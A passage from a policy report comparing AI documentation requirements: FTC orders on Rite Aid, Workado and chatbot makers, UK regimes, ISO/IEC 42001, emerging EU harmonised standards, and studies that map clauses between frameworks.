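- accuracy tests, and the data and components that could affect accuracy;
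- how the developers built the algorithms, and whether their methods made errors more likely for some groups;
- standard practice in the industry;
- where the system would operate, including the demographics of the area around each store;
- the rules for using it and the training of the staff who would do so;
- differences in accuracy between groups;
- whether customers could avoid the system and still use the shop.

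National Law Review's *FTC Settlement with Rite Aid Mandates AI System Assessment* counts about 40 technical requirements in all.

Rite Aid had to test any such system before use and at least once a year afterwards. According to DLA Piper (2024), the yearly tests had to take place in conditions close to those in the stores, and Rite Aid had to look for statistically significant bias by race, ethnicity, gender, sex, age and disability, separately and in combination. Combinations matter because a system can have acceptable error rates for women and for Black customers overall but still perform badly on Black women. If Rite Aid couldn't control the risks, it had to stop using the system.

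Other clauses covered daily operation. Rite Aid had to train staff every year, set standards for image quality, answer complaints within 30 days, and tell people when it added them to the database or acted against them because of a match. These notices and complaints would have created records of individual cases, which is roughly the purpose of the EU's automatic logs.

The chief executive had to certify compliance to the FTC every year, and the company had to keep any records showing that it had broken the order. An independent assessor would examine data security, but the terms these firms describe don't include an assessor for the face-matching itself. Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, warned that companies in future cases should expect one.

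Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, about three years before the ban was due to end, so it will presumably never write the assessment for a new facial recognition system. Bedoya called the order a baseline for other companies, but other retailers can choose whether to follow it.

### Two orders on accuracy claims

Two FTC orders from 2025 concern false advertising. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, according to National Law Review's *Workado Settles FTC Over Alleged Misrepresentations AI Accuracy*. The FTC alleged that the model behind the detector could effectively classify only academic writing. The other company, accessiBe, claimed its AI plug-in could make any website comply with the international guidelines on access for disabled people.

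The terms below come from the FTC's *Decision and Order* on Workado, issued in August 2025, and its *Decision and Order* on accessiBe, issued that April.

| | Workado | accessiBe |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about performance | Only with reliable evidence, held when the company makes the claim | The same |
| Test data and methods | A list of seven kinds of material to keep | Whatever the company relied on; no separate list |
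| Evidence against a claim | Must keep it | Must keep it |
| Sworn compliance reports | Four, one a year | One, after a year |
| Payment | None | $1 million |
| Term of the order | 20 years | 20 years |

Workado's list is unusually precise. The company must keep its test protocols, the reasons for its methods and metrics, the test data, and a description of where the data came from and how many examples belong to each class. It must also keep any statistical analysis, including preliminary results, and documents explaining how it processed the data, how it kept training data out of the test, and why the test suits the product's expected uses.

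An accuracy figure can depend heavily on how many examples of each class are in the test. Suppose a company tests a detector on 1,000 texts, of which AI wrote 980. A program that labels every text as AI-written would be right 980 times, so the company could report 98% accuracy. But the program would mislabel all 20 human-written texts, and on an equal mix of human and AI texts it would score 50%. An inspector with Workado's file could quickly spot such an imbalance.

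These records are at depth 3, because the FTC can demand them on ten days' notice and repeat the analysis. Annex IV requires test logs too, but it doesn't explicitly require developers to show that they kept training examples out of the test, or to keep every study that contradicts their claims. It also covers only high-risk systems, which normally wouldn't include a general-purpose text detector or a website plug-in. The FTC can therefore see much more about these two products than a European AI inspector can.

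Under the FTC's order, Workado needs test evidence only if it makes claims about how well its detector works, so it can sell an untested detector if it makes none. EPIC and the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the FTC to require independent testing, and the Center also wanted Workado to publish how well the detector works. The FTC declined, saying that the order already addressed the conduct in the complaint. The public therefore can't learn from the order how accurate the detector is, although it can see which records Workado must keep.

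The two orders define reliable evidence in the same words and have nearly identical clauses on record-keeping and inspection. National Law Review found a similar pattern in older privacy cases, where requirements from one settlement became standard in later ones. The FTC's orders are less tailored than they look, since much of the text is a template, and the agency's lawyers add a few clauses for each case.

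### Twenty-three questions about chatbots

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the agency order companies to file special reports for a study without accusing them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies that offer chatbots people may treat as companions. Truță (2025), in *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety*, lists them as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

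The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* contains 23 numbered questions, many with long lists of sub-questions. Each company had 45 days to reply under oath. The companies had to describe their pre-release tests, the thresholds a product had to meet and the job titles of those who approved it. They also had to list every safeguard they had considered or tested and explain each rejection.

Companies also had to report monthly revenue by age group, the number of minutes people spend in a chat, and any research linking the product to harm or to longer use. The FTC demanded user complaints, with identifying details removed, and documents, including drafts and internal chat messages, about concerns that employees had raised.

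A technical file would probably not contain most of this. Annex IV requires developers to explain their design choices and trade-offs, but a developer could do so without mentioning that the company had rejected a safety team's proposed time limit for teenagers because it would reduce use. The FTC specifically asks for this kind of information in its question about rejected safeguards.

But the order mainly collects what a company already knows, and one that can't answer fully may explain why. A company that never tested its chatbot on teenagers would have to say so, but the order wouldn't require it to run the test. The reports also stay mostly out of public view, because the FTC publishes confidential commercial information only in combined or anonymous form.

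The FTC sent all seven companies the same questions, so the order was in effect a template used once. Their usage figures should be fairly easy to compare. Complaints will be harder to compare because each company reports on its own ten most common topics. The order also gives earlier responses limited recognition by letting a company that has already given the FTC the same information identify its previous response.

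In its 1984 statement, the FTC took an unfavourable view of identical questions, saying that industry-wide rounds of demands for advertising evidence were costly and had "little or no law enforcement benefit" over requests to individual companies. This is useful support for tailored questions because the FTC had tried both approaches, but the statement gives no figures. It also concerns cases against advertisers, whereas the chatbot orders were for a study, where comparing companies is much of the purpose.

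### What the FTC has done since

The FTC can set aside an order long before its 20-year term ends. In December 2024 it ordered Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, to stop offering a service for generating customer reviews. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Ferguson later became chairman, and on 22 December 2025 the FTC set the order aside. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls this the agency's first action under the AI Action Plan, in which the White House told the FTC to review all its orders for undue burdens on AI innovation.

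The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* also gives legal reasons. The complaint didn't show that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, or that the company knew of such use, and the tool had legitimate uses such as drafting honest reviews. These are serious objections. The FTC also says in the decision that it will continue to act against companies that deceive people about what their AI can do, so the decision doesn't obviously threaten the orders against Workado and accessiBe. Still, a majority of commissioners can undo a settlement without new legislation, while the EU needed an amending regulation just to postpone its technical file requirement.

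In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) traces the proposal to a December 2025 executive order, which directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies when developers change a model's outputs because of state law. The FTC argues that AI companies promise the most accurate answers possible, so secretly steering answers towards another goal deceives customers. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the proposal names Colorado's new act and rejects compliance with state law as a defence. The FTC (2026) considers a state law of this kind "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal rules.

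Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* describes the concern about Colorado as a fear that companies will suppress correct results to avoid unequal outcomes between groups. The National Consumer Law Center objects in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC wrongly treats any attempt to remove bias as a loss of accuracy. EPIC (2026) denies that complying with state AI laws amounts to deception. The ACLU (2026) raises the First Amendment, which protects some uses of AI but not others.

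If the FTC adopted this view, companies might become more careful about what they write down. Suppose the hiring-tool company finds that its software marks down women who have taken parental leave, and corrects it. In the European file, the correction would count as evidence of good risk management, but an FTC lawyer could read the same record as evidence that the company altered its outputs. The company could probably protect itself by telling customers about the correction, since deception depends on what customers believe. Even so, a nervous company lawyer might advise engineers not to document it.

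The same executive order, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, instructed the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

### The UK's principles and its existing regulators

The British government set out its approach in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). It asks existing regulators to apply five principles:

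- safety, security and robustness;
- appropriate transparency and explainability;
- fairness;
- accountability and governance;
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision.

The principles have no legal force of their own and don't require a company to write anything, so the hiring-tool company could sell in Britain without a document on any of them. The records it must keep depend on which other laws apply.

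Data protection law has the widest reach. An organisation must write a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, and an employer that lets software rank applicants would normally need one. The assessment describes the processing and its purpose, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. The employer doesn't have to publish it, and must consult the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the privacy regulator, only if there is still a high risk that it can't reduce. However, the ICO can demand the document at any time. The law doesn't prescribe a bias test, so the only mention of bias in an assessment may be a statement that the employer considered it.

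The ICO can obtain more by asking questions. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over My AI, a chatbot launched that year, because it suspected that Snap had not properly assessed the risks, particularly to teenagers. Snap produced a better assessment, which the ICO accepted in 2024, but by then the chatbot had been available to millions of people for months.

The ICO has also audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools. It reported in November 2024 that some tools let recruiters filter out applicants with certain protected characteristics, and that others guessed people's gender or ethnicity from their names. It made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part. These audits took place before any scandal, so regulators who supervise case by case don't have to wait for harm.

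UK banking supervision comes closer to setting a standard template for records. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements to keep an inventory of all their important models, including AI models. The documentation should be detailed enough for an independent expert to understand how a model works, what it assumes and where it fails. The same credit-scoring software might therefore be documented fairly fully at one of these banks but not at a small lender.

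Parliament has not replaced this arrangement with a general AI law. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised legislation on the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, brought a private member's bill to create an AI authority, but such bills rarely become law without government support.

### The UK's register of public-sector algorithms

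The British government does have a template for its own tools, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which was first published in 2021 and tells public bodies how to describe an algorithm on a public website. The standard became mandatory for central government departments in February 2024, and the government later extended the requirement to agencies that deliver public services or deal directly with the public. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with people directly. The requirement comes from government policy rather than statute, and departments can withhold information for reasons such as national security.

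| Part of the record | What the department writes |
|---|---|
| Summary | The tool's name, a short description in plain English, a web page and a contact address |
| Ownership | The responsible organisation, team and senior official; any supplier, its role, how the department hired it and what data it can see |
| Description and rationale | What the tool does, its benefits, how staff did the work before, and the alternatives considered |
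| Decision process | How the tool fits into the decision, what it shows staff, how often they use it, who reviews the output, what training they need and how people can appeal |
| Technical specification | The system's design, stage of development and maintenance; each model's version, task, inputs, outputs and performance |
| Data | Sources, type and quantity; sensitive attributes; completeness and representativeness; cleaning, sharing, storage and access |
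| Risks | Impact assessments carried out, the main risks and the measures against them |

Many of these headings also appear in Annex IV. The British form also has a few fields that Annex IV lacks, such as the process used before the algorithm and how people can appeal. Those fields would help someone judge whether the department needed an algorithm at all. But the form doesn't require test logs or signed reports, and a department can fill the performance field with one figure or a vague sentence, so most records will be at depth 1 or 2.

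Their great advantage is that anyone can read them, but for a long time few were published. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that government had published only 33 records by that January, almost a year after the standard became mandatory. Departments have added more since. Nobody can work out what share of tools the register covers without a list of every tool in use, but a National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023 gives some idea. Of the 87 public bodies that replied, 37% (about 32) already used AI. Many of them probably had more than one tool, although not every tool would qualify for the register.

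### Tailored questions against a template

The table compares these records with the EU technical file. The depth figures are again judgements about the wording.

| Record | Who must write it | When | Who can see it | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid's system assessment | One company | After the alleged harm, before any new system | The company; FTC on request | 2–3 |
| Workado's test file | One company | After the alleged deception, before any new accuracy claim | FTC on request | 3 |
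| Chatbot reports | Seven companies | When the FTC opened its study | FTC; combined findings for the public | 2–3 |
| UK data protection assessment | Organisations that use personal data in risky ways | Before use | ICO, mostly on request | 1–2 |
| UK transparency record | Departments and some agencies | Once the tool is in public use | Everyone | 1–2 |
| EU technical file | Developers of high-risk systems | Before sale | Authorities on request | 2–3 |

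Tailored questions let an investigator who knows what went wrong ask about it. The FTC knew that Rite Aid's false matches varied between neighbourhoods, so it required an assessment of the area around each store. Someone drafting one form for every kind of AI would probably not have thought to ask for that. Regulators who ask separate questions are also less likely to share a blind spot, because a company can't prepare the same answer for all of them.

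But part of the depth of these records comes from the FTC's power to demand documents under oath and punish false answers, and a regulator could put the same power behind a standard form. Workado's list of test materials would suit almost any product that classifies things. If the EU added it to Annex IV, thousands of files might improve without regulators having to wait for a company to mislead its customers. Tailored questions may be most useful for finding out what a template should include.

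Delay is the stronger objection. Rite Aid had started using facial recognition eleven years before the settlement and stopped three years before it. The order's testing requirements came too late to help customers whom employees had wrongly accused in 2013. The ICO's recruitment audits show that a regulator can look earlier, but it can audit only a few companies in a large market, and an employer whose supplier wasn't audited learns little about its own tool.

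Records demanded case by case are also hard to compare. A buyer choosing between two text detectors can't use Workado's confidential file, and the rival may not have one. In the chatbot study, seven companies were asked for the same figures, which avoids some of this problem but makes the requests much less tailored.

A tailored question also works best when the answer is already on record. In December 2024 the Guardian reported on an internal analysis of a system that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used to look for fraud in benefit claims. The analysis had found a statistically significant disparity between groups in whom the system selected for investigation. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a highly specific freedom of information request. If the department had never tested the system for fairness, it would have replied that it held no such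 information.

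## Standards and the tables that map them to one another

Companies that want one file to serve several regimes often start from a crosswalk, a table that matches the clauses of one framework to those of another. These tables usually match voluntary standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, to laws such as the EU AI Act. Whether a long table with few gaps is good evidence that the regimes have converged depends on what its compiler meant by putting two clauses in the same row.

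### What a row claims

Suppose a table puts the EU Act's article on training data next to an ISO control on data quality (a control is a practice or safeguard that an organisation adopts). The compiler may mean only that both clauses concern data. The much stronger claim, that a company which satisfies one clause also satisfies the other, may hold in only one direction. A developer that has documented its data for the EU probably has most of what an ISO auditor wants to see on data quality, but a company that has satisfied the auditor may never have examined its data for discrimination, as the EU Act requires.

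NIST's 2024 guidance on mapping, IR 8477, gives people who compile crosswalks more exact terms for how two clauses relate. One clause can equal another, contain it, fall inside it, overlap with it or be unrelated to it. Many crosswalks have no such labels, so readers can't tell a full match from a slight overlap.

Chaining tables together makes this worse because it can match clauses that have no requirements in common. Suppose an EU clause requires a and b, an ISO clause requires b and c, and a NIST clause requires c and d. The EU and ISO clauses share b, and the ISO and NIST clauses share c, so it is reasonable to match each pair. But a three-column table puts all three clauses in one row, although the EU and NIST clauses share nothing.

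Even an accurate row in a mapping table usually leaves out most of the duty: who must write the record and when, who may read it, which result counts as a failure, and what happens to a company that gets it wrong.

Some compilers grade how closely each row matches. In *EU AI Act*, Saxton (2026) compared 31 items in the Act with a privately written set of controls for organisations that adopt AI. For 17 items a control meets the requirement directly, for 13 the match is partial, and one item is deliberately out of scope. The share of items with a matching control is therefore 97% if partial matches count and 55% if they don't. Saxton also discloses that AI helped draft the table on 9 November and that the author reviewed it the next day.

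The controls in that table are actions an organisation takes. The control matched to the Act's AI literacy duty requires basic training for staff and contractors, with a record of who completed it. An inspector could learn from the record that 200 people finished the course, but not whether any of them can now spot a bad ranking.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor sees

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires an organisation to write down the scope of its management system, its AI policy and objectives, and its method for assessing and treating risks. The organisation must also keep the results of its risk and impact assessments, evidence that staff are competent, the findings of internal audits and management reviews, and a record of problems and how it responded to them.

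An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data provenance, event logs and ways for staff to report concerns. The organisation names the controls it needs, and justifies leaving out the others, in a document called the statement of applicability. Two companies with the same certificate may therefore have adopted different controls, and a customer who sees only the certificates won't know.

The auditor first reads the documents to judge whether the organisation is ready, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether practice matches the documents. Shorter visits follow each year, and after three years the organisation has to renew the certificate.

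At the hiring-tool company, the auditor might pick one release, see that the company's procedure requires the data team's approval, and look for it. If the company ran a bias test, the auditor may well read the result. But the auditor checks whether the company has a suitable procedure and follows it. Nobody reruns the test or decides whether the tool treats applicants fairly. An employer in Denver who receives the certificate has only a depth 1 statement about the company, however much the auditor saw. Researchers have had decades to study whether firms certified under ISO 14001, the environmental standard, behave better, but ISO/IEC 42001 is too recent for such studies.

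### Guidance, vocabulary and templates

ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect people and society, but sets no requirements that a company could fail to meet. It covers when to do an assessment and what to record, including the system's purpose, data and setting, the people it affects, and the foreseeable benefits and harms. A company could use it to organise the impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, and a public employer could use it for the EU's fundamental rights assessment.

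ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) classifies the information people may want about an AI system, its models, its datasets and its context. If two vendors organise their descriptions this way, a buyer can more easily notice when one omits, for example, where its data came from. The standard doesn't set a minimum that every vendor must disclose.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) lists 72 outcomes in four parts, called govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. Organisations choose the outcomes that suit them, and NIST doesn't certify anyone or collect the documents. Texas offers a legal defence to companies that follow the framework, which gives some of them a reason to keep good records anyway.

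NIST is also working on a standard for documentation meant for outside readers. In March 2025 it started a pilot project to write "zero drafts", preliminary standards that it prepares with public input and then gives to private standards organisations. It published the draft on documenting datasets and models, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, in July 2026. NIST took comments until 16 September and may make the next version of the draft final. It then plans to submit the text to a standards organisation, which will consider whether to develop it further (ANSI, 2026), so a finished standard could take some time.

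NIST had not settled how detailed these templates should be when it consulted on its *Extended Outline* (2025). It asked first for comments on how the templates should balance detail and flexibility, which parts to require, recommend or merely suggest, and how to include information about testing. If the final standard only suggests the section on tests, two developers could both follow it even if one reported full results and the other reported none.

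### Why an ISO certificate doesn't satisfy the EU Act

The European Commission prefers international standards where they fit, according to *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, its Q&A page on standards for the AI Act. An agreement with ISO lets the European standards bodies adopt an ISO standard whole. But the Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 didn't fit, because its goals and definitions don't match the quality management system that the Act requires. It therefore requested a new standard from CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's recognised standards organisations.

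The two texts define risk differently. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation judges against its own objectives. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the public-comment draft of the new standard, defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. In the draft, harm means injury to health, interference with fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment.

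Suppose the hiring tool marks down people who have taken parental leave, and 3,000 applicants lose interviews because of it. The company estimates a 2% chance of a lawsuit costing €500,000, an expected loss of €10,000. Correcting the tool would cost €200,000. If the company considers only its own finances, the sensible choice is to buy insurance and leave the tool alone, which would do nothing to reduce the harm to applicants.

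ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess the consequences for individuals, groups and society, and to take the results into account when they assess risk. A conscientious company could protect applicants well under it. But the organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, whereas under the Act an authority can disagree with the company's judgement and order it to change the tool.

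The European draft also narrows "quality" to compliance with regulation, whereas in ISO 9001, the general quality standard, it includes customers' expectations. The hiring tool's customer is the employer, who may be satisfied with software that unfairly rejects applicants the employer never meets.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management system, which may extend to everything the company makes, whereas the Act's requirements apply to each high-risk system. A company with twenty high-risk systems could have one certificate but would still need twenty technical files.

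### The first European standard

EN 18286 is the first standard in support of the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's July notice, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026. The Commission then cited it in the EU's Official Journal, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October.

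The citation gives companies that follow the standard a presumption of conformity. As the European Commission explains, this moves the burden of proof to the authorities. An inspector who thinks a company's quality system breaks the Act must now prove it, rather than wait for the company to prove compliance. The presumption lasts only while the Journal lists the standard, and applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers.

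An annex to the October 2025 draft lists those requirements, though the published version may differ. Nearly all of them come from Article 17, the Act's list of quality management procedures. The others are monitoring after sale and the basic duty to draw up a technical file. For risk management, the draft gives a presumption only if the company also runs a risk system that complies with the Act's separate article on risk management. The annex doesn't list the articles on data, human oversight or accuracy. The hiring-tool company could therefore be legally presumed to have proper procedures for managing data, but not to have data suitable for ranking people.

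Most of the documents the draft requires are about the company. They cover the scope of its quality system, its policy and objectives, its procedures, how these fit together, and evidence that it follows the standard. This documentation must be common to all the company's AI systems and "written for an audience of auditors". That suits Article 17, which is about how developers organise their work. But it means the first presumption available under the Act depends on process records, the type that Power's account of auditing gives most reason to distrust.

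Another clause in the draft could temporarily make some technical files more detailed. Annex IV normally lets a company just list a standard, but where no cited standard fully covers one of the Act's requirements, the company must identify the gap in the technical file, justify its own solution and include "objective evidence" that the solution works. For now, that applies to data, accuracy and every other requirement outside quality management. A developer that finishes its file before the other standards arrive may therefore have to explain more than a competitor that finishes a year later, unless those standards themselves require detailed evidence.

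### The standards still missing

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas. The organisations missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. According to the European Parliament, every standard except the one on quality management was still in development on 21 October 2026. The table lists the main drafts, using the descriptions in *prEN 18286*.

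| Draft | Subject | Articles of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Supports 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12–14 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |

Further drafts cover event logs in detail and methods for evaluating language and vision systems. The two drafts that matter most for the hiring tool are on datasets and bias. The dataset standard relies on the bias standard for the Act's duties to look for and correct bias, so a delay to either would leave developers without a complete European method.

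*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reported in April that CEN and CENELEC had taken exceptional steps to finish the standards by the end of the year. Six of the most delayed drafts could go straight to publication after a favourable vote at the public comment stage. Apart from the quality management standard, the main drafts were still confidential, so the paper described their subjects without citing any clauses. An outsider couldn't tell whether the bias standard would require a developer to compare results between groups or only to have a procedure for considering bias.

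This secrecy would matter less if the standards contained only technical detail. But a committee of experts may end up deciding how much inequality between groups is acceptable, which is a political decision. The experts come from industry, civil society and universities and join through national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers but don't write the text. One practical argument for this arrangement is that a committee can revise a standard faster than Parliament can amend a law. Large companies, however, can more easily pay staff to attend meetings for several years. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, had asked the Commission for more openness in how these organisations develop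 the standards.

None of the drafts covers general-purpose models. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems, and by October 2026 it had not requested any for general-purpose models. The Commission refers developers of these models to the Code of Practice, which it describes as a comparable practical tool. But the European Parliament points out that the Code can't give a presumption of conformity. A standard would also be hard to write at present, because it would need tests that experts agree on, and they have none for risks such as hidden objectives.

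### What the mapping studies counted

Partnership on AI's 2024 comparison looked at whole policy frameworks. Later studies have compared individual duties and clauses, which match less closely.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the Act's duties on high-risk systems into eleven groups. Seven come from the ethics guidelines of an EU expert group, and the other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The paper turns each group into a list of checks with a source for each, and labels every check as either a control, such as a safeguard or procedure, or a test of how the system performs.

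The labels show that an ISO certificate could replace little of the checking. The first two groups contain seven checks on human oversight, all of them controls, and seven on robustness, five of them tests. Only one of the fourteen cites ISO/IEC 42001, and it concerns whether the organisation has defined and documented its arrangements for oversight. Eight cite a manual from ISACA, an association of IT auditors, and the other five rely on academic papers, EU privacy law or the ethics guidelines. A developer would therefore find most of the method for these two groups outside the ISO standard, though other groups may draw on it more.

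The tests in this mapping also vary in how much they would reveal. For stress testing, the assessor has to establish whether the company has exposed the system to extreme loads or unusual cases, and a plain "yes" (depth 1) might be enough. Buscemi and colleagues present their list as one possible reading of the Act and don't claim it is complete.

The draft European standard includes a table mapping its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. Most rows pair clauses with nearly the same title, such as "Support" with "Support", and some of the wording is shared too. According to notes in the draft, several clauses, including the one on quality policy, are ISO clauses modified so that the objectives come from regulation. A company could reuse its ISO policy almost word for word and still have the wrong objectives.

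The table has a blank beside two clauses in the draft, one on the strategy for complying with regulation and the other on operation and control. The second clause includes supply chains, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. ISO/IEC 42001 has controls on monitoring systems in use and on telling users about incidents, so that blank probably exaggerates the difference between the two documents. Filled rows can also make them look more alike than they are.

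A third mapping, a table in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026), matches seven concerns, such as logging and human oversight, across the EU Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework. Several of its references are wrong. For human oversight it cites NIST's Govern 6.3, but that series ends at 6.2. NIST's outcome on human oversight is Map 3.5, which the table places under transparency. The table also describes ISO control A.6.2.4, which covers verification and validation, as a control on activity records. A company that filed its evidence by this table would put some of it under the wrong headings and might not find out until an audit.

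| Mapping | What it compares | Number | What a match means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Policy frameworks | 8 frameworks | They call for similar documents |
| Buscemi and colleagues | Duties in the Act and ways to check them | 11 groups of duties | A cited source supports the check |
| Cilla Ugarte and colleagues | Concerns shared by three frameworks | 7 concerns | Each framework has a clause on the concern |
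| Saxton | Items in the Act and an organisation's controls | 31 items | A control meets the item fully or partly |

None of these numbers measures how much of a file written for one regime a company could submit under another. To measure that, someone would have to give a real file to an assessor from the other regime and count the items the assessor accepted.

### Evidence that software can read

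Cilla Ugarte and colleagues use the table of seven concerns as background to their proposal that training software produce compliance evidence as it runs, in one format for all three frameworks. They argue that most teams write compliance reports by hand, separately from the code that trains the model, so an auditor who asks for proof may get evidence that is six months old.

They start from OSCAL, a format that NIST developed for security controls. Cloud companies use it to show the US government that their services are secure. The proposal adds sixteen fields for AI, including the measure, the threshold, the reason for choosing that threshold and the risk behind the check. The process has four steps:

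1. A compliance officer writes each check as a short entry, for example that the ratio between women's and men's results must exceed 0.80.
2. The software runs the check on the data before training, or on the model's predictions afterwards.
3. If a check fails, the software logs the failure, warns the developer or stops the run, depending on the setting.
4. It saves the results, a list of failures to correct, and digital fingerprints of the data and the model.

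If the company later hands over a dataset, an inspector can use the fingerprints to confirm that it is the same one the software tested. Together with the data and the code, such a file could reach depth 3.

The team tried the system on a credit-scoring model, using a public dataset of 1,000 German borrowers and five checks. The model passed four and failed the one on age, with a ratio of 0.286 against a minimum of 0.50. After the team reweighted the data to correct for gender, the difference between men and women in the model's predictions was 0.012, and the model was right 79.5% of the time. The reweighting did not address age, so that failure remained.

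The result for gender is more confusing. The summary gives a ratio of 0.818, which passes the 0.80 threshold. A more detailed breakdown gives positive rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, for a ratio of 0.787, which fails. Those percentages match the shares of women and men whom the dataset labels as bad credit risks (109 of 310 and 191 of 690). If "positive" means a good credit risk instead, the rates are 64.84% and 72.32%, and the ratio is about 0.90, which passes comfortably.

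A common format made the discrepancy easy to find, but it doesn't show which of these numbers is right. Readers could recompute the rates because they were reported, whereas a report with only the word "pass" would have hidden the discrepancy.

The company also chooses the thresholds. In this trial, the ratio had to reach 0.80 for gender but only 0.50 for age, so a ratio of 0.60 would have failed for gender and passed for age. The field for justifying a threshold should discourage a company from picking whatever number its model can reach, provided someone reads the justification. The format also wouldn't stop a company from running the checks on ten test sets and submitting the best result. The FTC's order against Workado addresses that problem more directly by requiring Workado to keep evidence that contradicts its claims.

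Cilla Ugarte and colleagues expect that a single file referring to all three frameworks will end the need to document the same thing three times. That would reduce formatting work, but the trial tested only the software, not whether a European authority or an ISO auditor would accept its output. The lead author works for Venturalítica, the company behind the toolkit, but the code is open, so others can repeat the trial.

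### Bias testing in one row

The requirements on bias show how a single row in a mapping table can hide differences between frameworks. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues say the three frameworks have "three names for the same thing". Their row on data matches Article 10 of the Act with ISO control A.7.4, on data quality, and NIST's Measure 2.6. The NIST reference is another error, since Measure 2.6 covers safety and Measure 2.11 covers fairness and bias. The table below uses the corrected reference and shows the least that the hiring-tool company could write under each framework.

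| Framework | What it requires | A minimal entry for the hiring tool | Depth on bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act, Article 10 and Annex IV | Examine the data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination; document measures of discriminatory impact, with test logs and signed reports | Results for each group, a description of the test data, the logs and a signature | 2–3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, A.7.4 | Set requirements for data quality, document them and make sure the data meet them | "Fewer than 1% of CVs have missing fields. Requirement met." | 0 |
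| NIST framework, Measure 2.11 | Evaluate fairness and bias and document the results | One result, on a measure the company chose | 2, but with no outside reader |

The ISO entry could be entirely true even if the tool is biased. The company might train it on 50,000 past applications, complete and correctly labelled, from employers who rarely hired people returning from parental leave. The data would meet the company's quality requirement, and the tool would learn to mark those people down. A company can meet the control itself without comparing any groups. ISO's guidance on the control advises organisations to consider how bias affects fairness, and a good auditor may ask about it, but the guidance isn't binding.

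The wording of NIST's voluntary framework is closer to the Act's than the ISO standard's is, but of the two, only the ISO standard has certification. A customer who insists on an ISO certificate as proof of fairness may therefore be asking for the wrong document.

None of the three frameworks sets a pass mark. The 0.80 figure comes from 1978 American guidelines on employee selection, and the Act contains no equivalent. A company that wants one bias record for all three would do best to report how many people were in each group and how many of them the tool put forward, so that readers can apply their own thresholds.

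The row is still useful to a company that starts with the most demanding requirement, the European test, because it can give the result to its ISO auditor and use it for NIST's outcome with little extra work. A company that starts with the ISO entry and follows the row to Article 10 still has to run the whole test.

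## What companies have published and filed so far

Several frontier developers already write frameworks for both California's law and the EU Code, so their frameworks are the best evidence of whether one document now serves several laws. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published a framework. The European Commission's list of signatories shows that six of the twelve have signed the whole EU Code and that xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

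### One framework for two laws

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, comes closest to a single document for both California and the EU. It is the framework that California law requires, but in the EU it is only the public summary of a fuller framework that OpenAI must send to the AI Office.

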